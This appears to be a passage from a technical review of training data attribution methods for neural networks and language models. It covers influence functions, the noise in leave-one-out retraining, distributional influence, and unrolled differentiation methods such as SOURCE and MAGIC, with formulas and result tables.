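This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that heavier damping greatly improved the LDS of one iterative method. Heavier damping suppresses the flat directions, but it also makes the system easier to solve, and that benefit may outweigh the loss when the solver hasn't converged. If so, the best damping for an unconverged solver could be too heavy for one that converges.

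### Language models

EK-FAC made influence estimates possible for very large language models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Measuring an LDS for models of this size would require training them hundreds of times. Sindlinger and colleagues report that the first study at this scale examined influential examples qualitatively and found that surface features of the text affected the scores more than its meaning did.

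Sindlinger and colleagues cite work that used EK-FAC to rank training documents by influence in models of 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. This result is hard to interpret without knowing whether the model learned the fact from those documents.

To address this problem in their own experiment, they compared models trained with and without the sentences that had a chosen property. They kept only the test questions that the model trained on the full corpus got right and the one trained on the filtered corpus got wrong. The removed sentences are likely to have caused the correct answers to these questions.

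The models had GPT-2's design, with 125 million parameters for training sets of 68 million to 1.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and 356 million parameters for 5.6 billion tokens. Each grammatical question was a pair of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, and the model was right if it gave the correct one a higher probability. The four patterns were:

- reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself" against "The boy hurt herself";
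- negative polarity items, as in "I'm not playing anymore" against "I'm playing anymore";
- quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars" against "There are all cars";
- questions whose wh-word must stay with its noun, as in "Which girls ran?" against "Which ran girls?".

Sindlinger and colleagues compared three methods that differ in how they treat curvature. GradSim ignores it and compares gradients directly. TrackStar uses an empirical Fisher matrix, estimated from both training and test gradients. The third is K-FAC without the eigenvalue correction. All three compressed the gradients by random projection and scaled them to unit length, so the scores measure how similar two gradients are in direction and cannot predict how much the loss would change.

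Each sentence in a sample of five million received a score equal to its influence on the correct test sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. The table gives the results for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. Its last three columns show the percentage of the ten highest-scoring sentences that had the property.

| Pattern | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, filtered data | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
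|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Wh-questions | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |

K-FAC did best on all four patterns. TrackStar did worse than GradSim on wh-questions, so correcting for curvature with a poor approximation can be worse than ignoring curvature. However, the wh-question results are uncertain because, in a hand-checked sample, only 62% of the sentences the filter selected had the pattern, and the filter missed 38% of the sentences that did.

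For facts such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", they removed sentences that mentioned both entities, and sentences that mentioned only one if that entity was rare enough. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both entities for the model above, and at most 26% for a model trained on Wikipedia.

Both percentages are far above chance, but the test is weaker for facts than for grammar. On Wikipedia, there were 261 facts that only the full model got right and 158 that only the filtered one did. For negative polarity items, the corresponding numbers were 33 and 1. Removing text about a fact should rarely help a model learn it. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that filtering removed competing answers, since a model that has never seen "Warsaw" may find it easier to choose "Prague" as the Czech capital. They also trained only one model of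 each kind, and the two saw their data in different orders, so many of the 261 differences may be unrelated to the missing sentences.

Most of the high-scoring sentences without the property were still related to it. For a test sentence like "The boy hurt himself", K-FAC might select a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee", which also links a pronoun to its subject. On Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten for factual questions mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. About a fifth were fragments without a full verb, such as a place name and a date. The paper attributes these fragments to scaling all gradients to the same length.

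The percentages in the table aren't error rates, because a related sentence could have a real effect on the model. The ranking also depended on having an incorrect sentence for comparison. For reflexives and negative polarity items, influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the property reliably. Someone investigating an ordinary model output may have no suitable incorrect version.

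### Three tests that measure different things

Researchers have checked influence estimates against retraining without the data, against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) and against data known to have caused a behaviour. Passing one of these tests doesn't guarantee passing another.

Estimates can match the PBRF and still be almost unrelated to the results of retraining, as they were in Bae and colleagues' networks. The PBRF is still a good way to compare LiSSA, EK-FAC and ASTRA without training hundreds of models, but a close match to it doesn't show whether the highest-scoring examples caused a particular behaviour.

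Even perfect predictions of leave-one-out retraining can fail to identify the training data behind a model's behaviour. Suppose a model estimates the mean of 100 numbers, of which 80 are 1, ten are 0 and ten are 3. The estimate is 1.1, and we want to know which data explain its low loss on a test value of 1. Removing a single 1 raises the loss by 0.0001, while removing a single 0 raises it by 0.0012, because the 0s offset the 3s. An exact leave-one-out ranking therefore places all ten 0s above every 1. Yet removing all the 1s multiplies the loss by 25, far more than removing all the 0s does.

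Language models learn grammar from many sentences that show the same patterns, so they likely have the same problem. A method that ranked individual removals perfectly could still score badly in Sindlinger and colleagues' test, which removes all the sentences with a property at once. The LDS doesn't test this kind of removal, because a random half of the data usually keeps about half of the sentences with any common property.

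Passing the retrieval test is also weak evidence that the scores predict retraining. All of the top ten results from BM25, a keyword search that gives rare words more weight, were sentences with reflexives, compared with 30% for K-FAC. BM25 doesn't use the model, so it would give the same ranking for a model that had learned nothing. Bae and colleagues object to such indirect tests because the tests make it hard to tell whether a change to the algorithm has improved the estimate.

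In a small comparison in their appendix, Sindlinger and colleagues applied EK-FAC in two ways, one with compressed gradients and one with a low-rank approximation of the test gradients. Across the sentences with a given property, the low-rank version's scores had Spearman correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from the other versions. But its percentage of top-ten sentences with the property was at most 6 points below the best version's. This is a rough check, with only 16 test pairs per pattern, but it shows that retrieval results can stay similar when the scores differ greatly. The LDS is more sensitive to wrong scores, since it adds up the scores of half the training set and one badly wrong score can spoil many predictions.

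A more direct check of a retrieved set is to remove the highest-scoring examples together, retrain and see whether the behaviour disappears. Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences based on their properties rather than their scores, so the experiment can't show whether the related sentences that K-FAC ranked highly, such as those about a boy and his knee, helped the model learn reflexives.

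## When retraining itself is random

Retraining a neural network gives a different result each time, because the starting parameters and the batch order are random. A simple check of an influence estimate, removing data and retraining once, would need retraining to give a single result. Hardware adds a little more randomness, because parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order, and rounding then changes the totals slightly. Work by Kwok and colleagues on early perturbations suggests that differences this small can be enough to make two runs diverge.

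If we train once with an example and once without it, the change we measure is the effect of the removal plus this noise.

### What the noise does to a comparison

Suppose we retrain once for each of many removed examples. Write each measured effect as a true effect t plus noise e, where t is the average effect over many training runs and e is unrelated to it. A perfect method would predict t every time. Its covariance with the measured effects is the variance of t, so its Pearson correlation with them is

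r = 1 / √(1 + variance(e) / variance(t))

If the noise variance is nine times the variance of the true effects, the correlation r between measured and true effects is 1/√10, or about 0.32. A method whose predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with the true effects would have a correlation of about 0.6 × 0.32, or 0.19, with the measured ones.

A ratio of nine is realistic. With that ratio, two independent sets of measurements would correlate at 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. When K and Søgaard changed the data order on MNIST, their two sets of leave-one-out results had a Pearson correlation of 0.112. With different starting parameters it was 0.043, and on the handwritten letters 0.008. The square roots of these numbers give the highest scores that perfect predictions of the average effect could expect, which are about 0.33, 0.21 and 0.09. (These are rough, because the published correlations are themselves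 averages over test images.)

Establishing the effect of one particular example can take far more runs. Suppose the test loss has a standard deviation of σ from run to run, and removing the example changes its average by δ. If we train R models with the example and R without, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/R). To count as detected at the usual 5% level, the difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of that, δ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, so

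R = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

When σ is twenty times δ, this comes to about 6,300 runs with the example and 6,300 without it. We can reuse the first set for every example we test, but we need a new set of runs for each removal.

### How noisy the measured effects are

Basu and colleagues checked for noise in training after finding almost no correlation between influence estimates and retraining results on ImageNet. They trained the same ResNet50 for two more passes through all the data, without removing anything. The share of photographs for which the right class was among the model's top five guesses barely moved, from 92.302% to 92.336%. But the loss on one of their two test photographs fell by 0.679, and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Removing one photograph out of 1.2 million is unlikely to change the loss by close to 0.679.

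This check doesn't measure noise by itself, because a single continuation can't show how much the change in loss varies between runs. Only that variation lowers the correlation. If two more passes always lowered that loss by 0.679, every leave-one-out result for the photograph would shift by the same amount and the correlation would not change. Basu and colleagues suspect that incomplete convergence helped make their retraining results so noisy, although their model's gradient had a length of 20.18, only somewhat larger than the 15.89 of a standard pre-trained ResNet50.

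Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured the noise more systematically. They used datasets small enough to test every pairing of a training image with a test image. The MNIST dataset, limited to three digits, had 150 training images and 135,000 pairs, and the CIFAR-10 dataset had 500 training images and 250,000 pairs. For each removal, they trained a two-layer convolutional network ten times with the image and ten times without it, and kept the last five checkpoints of each run. They tested whether the average change in loss differed from zero. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the removal had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. The table gives the average p-values.

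| What varied between runs | MNIST, three digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting parameters | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Batch order only | 0.025 | 0.487 |

Only the MNIST network with fixed starting parameters had effects that typically stood out from the noise. Even there, adding a third layer raised the average p-value from 0.025 to 0.370. A vision transformer with about as many trainable parameters as the three-layer network had an average p-value of 0.786.

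These p-values are only a rough guide. If no removal had any effect, a sound test would give p-values averaging 0.5, so an average of 0.692 suggests that the test is miscalibrated. It treats all 2,500 pairings of 50 models with 50 others as separate samples, although each set of 50 comes from only ten training runs, which biases the p-values downward. It also does not account for the starting parameters shared by runs with and without an image, which biases the p-values upward. The comparisons between settings are more trustworthy because they all used the same test.

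A few pairs did stand out from the noise in most of the experiments. Nguyen and colleagues recommend evaluating attribution methods on such pairs, and trusting the estimates only where the noise is low. Finding these pairs requires repeated retraining. They also warn against estimates that vary less than the effects themselves. A method that compares only the directions of two gradients had an average p-value of 0.003 on MNIST with random starting parameters, compared with 0.331 for actual retraining.

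### Predicting a distribution instead of a model

Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat a dataset as determining a probability distribution over trained models, from which each training run draws one model at random. They propose that an attribution method should predict how removing an example from the dataset changes this distribution.

The average effect can hide differences that matter. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) compares two training examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by one point, but only in one run out of ten. The average gain is the same. Someone who retrains once can rely on a gain only from removing the first, but someone who trains many models and keeps the best would do better to remove the second.

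Mlodozeniec and colleagues call the difference between the two distributions distributional influence, and they give three ways to measure it. Let X be the output of a model trained on all the data, and Y the output of one trained without example k:

mean influence = average of X − average of Y

variance influence = variance of Y − variance of X

Wasserstein influence = W₂(X, Y)

The Wasserstein distance W₂ is the smallest root-mean-square distance that values have to move to turn one distribution into another. If both distributions come from the same number of runs and each run gives a single number, we can compute W₂ by sorting each set of numbers, pairing them in order and taking the root mean square of the differences.

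For example, suppose that half of all runs on the full data give 0.9 and the other half give 1.1. Removing example A changes these values to 1.0 and 1.2, so the average rises by 0.1, the variance stays the same and the Wasserstein distance is 0.1. Removing example B instead changes them to 0.5 and 1.5. The average stays the same, so ranking by mean influence would put B below A, even though the variance rises from 0.01 to 0.25 and the distance is 0.4.

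To estimate these quantities without retraining, we can train several models on the full data and shift each by its own influence estimate. The shifted models stand in for models trained without the example. If every model shifted by the same amount, only the average would change, so any predicted change in variance comes from differences between the models' influence scores, the instability that K and Søgaard saw as a defect.

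Mlodozeniec and colleagues show the difference on a regression problem with one input. Removing the point with the largest mean influence shifted the predictions at a chosen test input. A different point had the largest Wasserstein influence, and removing it moved the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. On MNIST, they used influence functions to find images whose removal would reduce the variance of an output while hardly changing its mean. Retraining without those images had the predicted effect. The method chose different images for changing the mean.

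They also ranked 20 random subsets of the training data, each missing a tenth of the examples, by retraining 50 models on each subset. The rankings by mean and by variance shared 8% of their top tenth on a dataset of concrete strengths and 11% on MNIST, about what chance would give. The rankings by mean and by Wasserstein distance shared 47% on the concrete dataset and 54% on MNIST. Noise probably exaggerates the disagreement between the mean and variance rankings. A variance estimated from 50 runs has a standard error of about 20% if the outputs are normally distributed, and removing a random tenth of the data may well change the variance by less than that.

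Only unrolled differentiation, which differentiates through every training step, predicted the variance changes well in these experiments. Influence functions did not, although they succeeded with the selected MNIST images, where the predicted changes were large.

Variance and Wasserstein distance also depend on the size of the predicted shifts, which the linear datamodelling score (LDS) does not measure. EK-FAC can get this size wrong by a large factor. To correct it without retraining, Mlodozeniec and colleagues multiply training gradients by the true Hessian and then by EK-FAC's approximate inverse. An accurate inverse would return the original gradients, so they choose the scaling factor that brings the results closest to the originals. The correction improved the scores only slightly, but without it the predicted distributions looked unreasonable.

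### Is leave-one-out retraining only noisy?

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution of trained models, so detecting the change takes many runs. Influence estimates can therefore correlate poorly with a few retrained models even when they predict the distribution accurately.

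Their evidence comes from a small network trained on the concrete data. Predictions for individual runs had almost no correlation with the results of retraining. When they averaged both over more random seeds, the correlation rose, approaching 0.9 with several hundred seeds. The original and retrained models used independent seeds, so the agreement didn't depend on matching up their training runs.

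This is good evidence that noise can hide accurate predictions, but the predictions came from unrolled differentiation. Extending the conclusion to influence functions relies on a theorem that links the two methods after long training, and the theorem's assumptions may not hold for a given network.

Averaging is one way to tell noise from error. The table shows the expected correlations when a single run's noise variance is nine times the variance of the true effects.

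| Runs averaged per removal | Perfect predictions | Predictions that correlate at 0.6 with the true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 9 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The two methods would be hard to tell apart in a sample of 40 examples with only one run per removal. By a thousand runs per removal, the second method has stopped improving at 0.6, so noise can't explain the rest of the gap.

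Randomness in retraining does not fully explain several earlier results. Basu and colleagues' Iris network without weight decay reached a correlation of only about 0.5, although its training had almost no randomness. ASTRA's LDS levelled off at around 0.6 even though the ground truth averaged many retrained models.

Averaging over more runs can't remove every error. For the loss with two valleys, the formula predicted only a third of the average shift from cold starts, because a few of them ended in the other valley. Shifting each trained model by its influence estimate wouldn't help, because the shift is too small to move a model from one valley to the other. The predicted distribution would have the wrong proportion of models in each valley, however many we trained.

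Nguyen and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. On the three MNIST digits with random starting parameters, they averaged over ten runs, and no method they tested had average scores that correlated with the average effects of retraining. If the noise ratio were nine, perfect predictions would have reached a correlation of about 0.73 with that many runs, so either the noise was much larger or the estimates were wrong. The spread of the influence scores did correlate with the spread of the true effects, which suggests that the methods could identify noisy pairs even when their estimates of the average effect were wrong.

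### Ways to reduce the noise

Averaging over random seeds divides the standard error by the square root of the number of runs. It also changes what is measured, from an example's effect on a particular model to its average effect under a training procedure. If removing an example raises the loss by 0.1 in half of all runs and lowers it by 0.1 in the other half, its average effect is zero, even though removing it changes the loss in every run. The average is useful for choosing data for future models, but it may do little to explain why one deployed model gave a certain answer.

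Panda and colleagues try to avoid the repeated runs. They define influence by how easily a statistical test could distinguish models trained with the example from models trained without it, then estimate this from a single run. At each step they compare the test gradient with the gradients of batches that do and don't contain the example. Their scores were more consistent across data orders than those of influence functions, TRAK or TracIn, though consistent scores can still be wrong. A single run also has only one set of starting parameters, so it can't show how the effect varies with them.

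Removing large random subsets increases the effect rather than reducing the noise. If the effects of 50,000 examples add up, the standard deviation of the effects is about 112 times as large for removing random halves as for removing single examples. If the noise has a standard deviation twenty times that of the single-example effects, perfect predictions would correlate at only 0.05 with the measured effects of single removals, but at 0.98 with those of removing random halves, with one retraining run per removal. Basu and colleagues suggest measuring groups for the same reason.

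But an example's effect in half a dataset can differ from its effect in the whole. For instance, a duplicate that masks the example's effect in the full dataset is missing from a random half about half the time. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead removed a tenth of the data, which keeps the comparison closer to the original dataset. By the same calculation, the effects would still vary about 67 times as much as those of single removals.

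Fixing all the randomness means using the same starting parameters, batches and random numbers in both runs, on hardware that adds numbers in a fixed order. Reusing the random seed isn't enough, because shuffling a dataset with one fewer example can change every batch. Nguyen and colleagues kept the example in the dataset and set the weight of its loss to zero, which lets the same seed produce the same batches.

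If the test losses of paired runs have correlation ρ, pairing multiplies the number of runs needed to detect an average effect by 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.99, the earlier figure of 6,300 drops to 63 pairs. The reduction shrinks as the paired runs diverge and disappears if their losses become uncorrelated.

With a single pair of runs, the difference in loss is entirely due to the removal, but it is specific to that starting point and data order. Panda and colleagues trained two networks on MNIST with the data in the same order, except that they swapped two images of the same class. Existing attribution methods gave one of these images a high score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later. Fixing the order would make such a score repeatable, but would not make it apply to other orders.

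It would also make the trained parameters an ordinary function of each example's weight, which can be differentiated one training step at a time.

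## Differentiating through the training run

Unrolled differentiation computes how a small change in a training example's weight would affect the final parameters by differentiating through each step of a training run, with the starting parameters and batch order fixed. Because it predicts the change in the outcome of that particular run, it works even if the loss has many minima or training stops before reaching one. Its estimates can still differ from the results of retraining because it uses a derivative to predict the effect of removing a whole example.

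Unrolling differs most clearly from the influence formula when training has two stages. Suppose we train on 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 until the estimate reaches 1, then fine-tune on a new number, 3, and stop halfway, at an estimate of 2. If we leave the number 2 out of the first stage, that stage ends at 0.75 and fine-tuning ends at 1.875, a change of −0.125 in the final estimate. Unrolling predicts a change of −0.1, because it predicts −0.2 for the first stage and fine-tuning halves that. The influence formula, applied to all six numbers at the final estimate, predicts no change, because that estimate fits the number 2 exactly and the gradient of its loss is therefore zero.

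According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, influence functions cannot distinguish between training stages. They assume that the final parameters are optimal for all the data, but a model may have forgotten some of what it learned in the first stage.

### Working forwards or backwards

The simplest way to unroll a run is to update the response alongside the parameters. Mlodozeniec and colleagues do this with automatic differentiation, so they never write out a Hessian or store earlier steps. Computation grows in proportion to the length of training, but memory doesn't. However, we need a separate response, a vector as large as the model, for every example or group that we might remove. This forward method therefore suits a few removals and many test cases.

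Working backwards suits the opposite case. Let uₜ be the derivative of the final test loss with respect to the parameters at step t. It starts as the ordinary test gradient at the end of training, and for plain gradient descent each step back gives

uₜ = (I − ηₜHₜ) uₜ₊₁

predicted change on removing example k = (1/n) × sum over t of ηₜ uₜ₊₁ᵀ ∇ℓₖ(θₜ)

TracIn's sum has the same form, but uses the test gradient at step t in place of uₜ₊₁. One backward pass scores every training example for one test case. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that these scores also give a prediction for every subset we might remove.

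Differentiating through the training run is difficult because the backward pass needs the parameters from every step, in reverse order. Storing one step of a model with 86 million parameters takes about 1 gigabyte at four bytes a number, counting the two running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps for each parameter. Storing a run of 30,518 steps would take about 31 terabytes. Some earlier work avoided this by differentiating through only the last pass through the data, which ignores the effect each example had in earlier passes.

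The REPLAY algorithm stores about log T of these states and recomputes the others as needed. It takes about T + T log T training steps in total. With logarithms to base 2, the run above would require 15 stored states and about 16 times the original training computation. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* describes the computation as comparable to that of training, which is true only in a loose sense. Each new test case also needs another backward pass.

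### SOURCE

SOURCE, the method introduced in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, avoids going through every step. It divides the run into segments and treats the gradients and the Hessian as having the same distribution throughout each one. A segment might be a training stage, or a period in which the curvature changes little. The recursion then has a closed form. For K steps at learning rate η, along a direction with curvature μ,

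response at the end = (1 − ημ)ᴷ × response at the start + [1 − (1 − ημ)ᴷ]/μ × average gradient of ℓₖ

The first term carries forward the effect of earlier segments, and the second adds the effect of the current segment. With a single long segment that ends at a minimum, the first term vanishes and the second becomes the influence formula.

Flat directions count for less in a shorter segment. After 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, a direction with curvature 0.01 gets a multiplier of 9.5 instead of 100. LiSSA gave the same 9.5 when it stopped after 100 steps. That was a numerical error in LiSSA, but the smaller multiplier is correct here because 100 training steps are too few to move the parameters far in that direction.

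The experiments used six checkpoints per run and EK-FAC for the curvature. SOURCE predicted retraining better than existing methods in regression, image classification, text classification and language modelling, most clearly when training had not converged or had several stages. It was also better at finding the training examples whose removal would make a model misclassify a given test case. However, SOURCE inherits EK-FAC's errors. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* shows how to replace EK-FAC with ASTRA, which takes hundreds of extra iterations.

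### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses REPLAY to compute the derivative exactly for whole training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom call it the exact influence function because it is a derivative with respect to the example weights, but it differentiates through the training run instead of assuming a minimum. They retrain with the same initialisation and data order, so a perfect prediction is possible in principle.

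They tested MAGIC by removing random 1% subsets of the training data. For a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's linear datamodelling score (LDS) was 0.96, while the existing methods, TRAK and influence functions computed with EK-FAC, reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss, whereas the other methods' predictions had to be rescaled before they could be plotted with the true losses.

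These are the best results that any method in this field has reported against retraining of full-sized networks, but the comparison favours MAGIC because it concerns a single training run. An example's effect on a particular run depends on when the run used it, and influence functions use only the final model. In the ASTRA experiments, which averaged over many retraining runs and removed half the data, using a more accurate solver and averaging over several models raised the score for a ResNet-9 from 0.25 to 0.6. MAGIC's advantage therefore probably comes partly from avoiding the errors in EK-FAC and partly from predicting the outcome of a single run.

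Ilyas and Engstrom note that averaging MAGIC's predictions over random seeds would also predict the average effect of a removal. That would take a separate training run and backward pass for every seed.

### Making training smooth enough

An exact derivative is useful only if it stays roughly constant over the change we want to predict. Ilyas and Engstrom call training smooth if a small change in the example weights makes only a small change in the derivative. Doubling a small change in one weight should then roughly double its effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth in this sense, and Ilyas and Engstrom argue that no method that adds up scores for individual examples can predict well for them.

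A small detail in Adam and its variant AdamW can cause the problem. Both divide each parameter's update by √v, where v is a running average of that parameter's squared gradients. The derivative of √v is 1/(2√v), which grows without limit as v approaches zero. Adding a constant c inside the root limits the derivative to 1/(2√c), which is 500 for c = 10⁻⁶ and 50 for c = 10⁻⁴.

The constant also changes training. Suppose a parameter's gradients stay near 10⁻⁴, so v is about 10⁻⁸. Ordinary Adam moves that parameter by about one learning rate per step. With c = 10⁻⁶, the parameter moves a tenth as far, and with c = 10⁻⁴, a hundredth as far.

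Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) found in *MathaMAGICal* that the workable range of c can be narrow in a model with 86 million parameters. Over a short stretch of training, c = 0 gave infinite or undefined scores, while c = 10⁻⁶ gave an LDS of 0.96. In full training runs with c = 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻², the model didn't learn arithmetic, the skill they wanted to study. It solved none of 200 test problems, while the same model with conventional training solved 189. They list no full run with c = 10⁻⁶, so it's unclear whether that value would also work for a whole run.

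Ilyas and Engstrom are more optimistic. They cite Engstrom and colleagues, who introduced REPLAY and found that one can often construct a smooth counterpart to a non-smooth training procedure. But good predictions for the smooth counterpart may not apply to an existing model whose training was not smooth.

### A test on models learning arithmetic

Lee and colleagues trained models of 86 and 152 million parameters from scratch on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The training data included problems that multiply and then add. They kept problems that add and then multiply (for instance, take 7, add 45, then multiply by 3) only for testing. They used MAGIC to score blocks of 512 tokens by their effect on loss on the test problems.

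Differentiating through a full run of the smaller model failed. The derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backward through training, which compounds to a factor of at least 10⁵² over 30,518 steps. Single-precision numbers can't exceed about 3 × 10³⁸, and 44.7% of the scores came out infinite or undefined. A number format with a larger range would not have helped much, because the largest finite score was 5.5 × 10³⁰, and removing training data can't change a loss by anywhere near that much.

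They then repeated a run with a cap on the size of the derivative during the backward pass. The cap left the trained model unchanged and made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. Neither differs reliably from zero, since each comes from only 12 retrained models. The capped scores are also no longer the exact derivative, so this result provides little evidence about MAGIC itself.

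Differentiating through short stretches of training worked much better. Lee and colleagues started from a saved checkpoint, trained for a further 25 to 400 steps and differentiated through only those steps. To check the predictions, they removed 1% of the blocks and retrained from the same checkpoint in the same data order. They restored the optimiser's running averages as well as the model's parameters, because restarting the averages from zero would have changed the first few updates and made the run different from the one the scores describe.

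| Model | Training covered by the derivative | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 152 million | 100 steps of 512 blocks | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| 86 million | 25 steps of 512 blocks | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| 86 million | 100 steps of 256 blocks | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 86 million | 200 steps of 256 blocks | 0.28 |
| 86 million | 400 steps of 256 blocks | −0.08 |

The first row gives the medians for four stretches, from before the larger model could solve any test problem to when it solved most of them. The median was lowest when the model was just starting to solve some. Predictions for the smaller model became useless by 400 steps. Overflow can't be the reason, because a growth rate of 0.5% per step would have enlarged the derivative only about sevenfold by then. More likely, the effect of a removal had stopped being proportional to its size. A stretch with 64 blocks per step scored only 0.08, but smaller batches also meant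 more steps, so the experiment can't separate the effect of batch size from that of the number of steps.

MAGIC scored at least 0.57 on six of these stretches, while a simple product of gradients at the starting checkpoint scored between −0.08 and 0.21. Lee and colleagues could not compare MAGIC with SOURCE or TrackStar, the only curvature-based influence method they planned to run, because neither produced scores within their computing budget. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much better MAGIC is than an ordinary influence function.

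The accurate scores applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimiser, the rankings of the same blocks correlated across runs at between −0.01 and 0.09. The kinds of text that had large effects did carry over. Worked examples were two to three times as common among the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the full dataset.

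Those helpful and harmful scores largely cancelled, so the average score for worked examples was close to zero. But when Lee and colleagues removed all the worked examples and trained for eight passes through the remaining data, the model solved none of the 200 test problems. When they removed the same number of random blocks instead, it solved 148. Adding up scores that are accurate for small removals would not have predicted this difference.

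### Why diverging runs can still be predictable

These successes seem to conflict with the finding by Schioppa and colleagues that a small change in an example's weight makes two training runs diverge exponentially. Fixing the randomness doesn't explain the difference, because Schioppa and colleagues also fixed the batch order and dropout. Doing so makes retraining give the same result each time, but runs can still diverge when an example's weight changes slightly.

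But the gap between two runs can grow exponentially during training and still be proportional to its initial size. If each step multiplies the gap by 1.01, it is about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 steps, but doubling the initial gap still doubles the final one. Unrolling includes this growth in the derivative. The scores that faded in the earlier experiments didn't include it because they came from a single checkpoint.

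The prediction fails once the gap between the two runs is large enough for their curvature to differ noticeably, and a smaller perturbation takes longer to produce a gap that large. Schioppa and colleagues subtracted a hundredth of one example's loss at every step. Removing a random 1% of CIFAR-10 changes the total weight by the same hundredth, but spreads the change over 500 images whose individual gradients largely cancel. Apart from a slight overall reduction in the gradient, the perturbation is about √500, or 22, times smaller. If the gap doubles every 530 to 2,300 steps, as it did for BERT, that delays the failure by roughly 2,400 to 10,300 steps. The estimate is rough because the growth rate depends on the model and optimiser.

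How large a change the derivative can predict depends on how smoothly training responds to it. Near the top of the hump in the two-valley example, a small change in the loss switched training to the other valley, so even the exact derivative failed. A smooth procedure has no such sudden switches within the range of changes we want to predict. MAGIC's results suggest that full CIFAR-10 training runs and fine-tuning runs can be smooth enough to predict the effect of removing 1% of the training data, but the arithmetic results suggest that longer runs from scratch may not be.

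### When unrolling and influence functions agree

Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that the unrolled response approaches the ordinary influence function as training continues, under conditions that many non-convex losses could meet. The idea is simple if we imagine gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The response r then changes at the rate

−H r + ∇ℓₖ

The first part pulls the response back, and the second pushes it forward. They balance when H r = ∇ℓₖ, the equation behind the influence formula. By the theorem, the response approaches the pseudoinverse solution, H⁺∇ℓₖ, plus a component along any flat directions. That component depends on the path training took and may never converge.

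The proof covers plain gradient descent on random batches and makes six assumptions.

1. The Hessian of the training loss and the gradient of the removed example's loss are bounded, and neither changes abruptly as the parameters move.
2. The learning rate shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that training could still travel any distance. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on qualifies.
3. The parameters and the response stay bounded throughout training.
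4. At every local minimum, the gradient of the removed example's loss has no component along the flat directions. Otherwise each step would push the response further that way, with nothing to pull it back.
5. Curvatures at the minima may be zero, but any that are not zero stay above some fixed positive value.
6. Near the minima, gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges at a uniform rate, fast enough that its distance from the end point, added up over time, is finite.

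Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider the sixth assumption the most substantial, but still much weaker than the usual requirement that the loss be strongly convex. The fourth assumption holds automatically for flat directions that come from a symmetry of the network, such as rescaling the weights on either side of a unit, because moving along these directions doesn't change the loss on any example.

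The theorem also requires the run to end at a local minimum. At a saddle point, the slightest change in the loss can send the parameters away from it, so the response grows without limit. This restriction is serious if Schioppa and colleagues are right that neural networks usually converge to saddle points. The arithmetic models don't fit the theorem either. They were trained with AdamW instead of plain gradient descent, and their derivatives grew throughout the run instead of levelling off.

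To check the theorem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained a network on the UCI Concrete data and compared the changes predicted by unrolling with those predicted by influence functions. The correlation between the two rose during training and reached about 90% late in the run. It was higher with smaller learning rates, as the theorem implies. The test gradient had almost no component along the flat directions, so the part of the response that influence functions miss barely affected the predictions. This is good evidence for the theorem on one small problem, but the experiment didn't compare either prediction with actual retraining.

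The theorem helps to explain why influence functions can work for a loss with many minima. The run must settle into one minimum, and training must last long enough for the response to settle too. The response settles more slowly where the curvature is lower, and in flat directions it can take longer than most training runs last. For example, the MNIST network in the same paper trained for 1,560 steps with weight decay of 0.001. Along a direction where weight decay supplies all the curvature, the response would reach only about 37% of the value given by the influence formula, assuming a constant learning rate after the warm-up. SOURCE would account for this shortfall, which the influence formula ignores.

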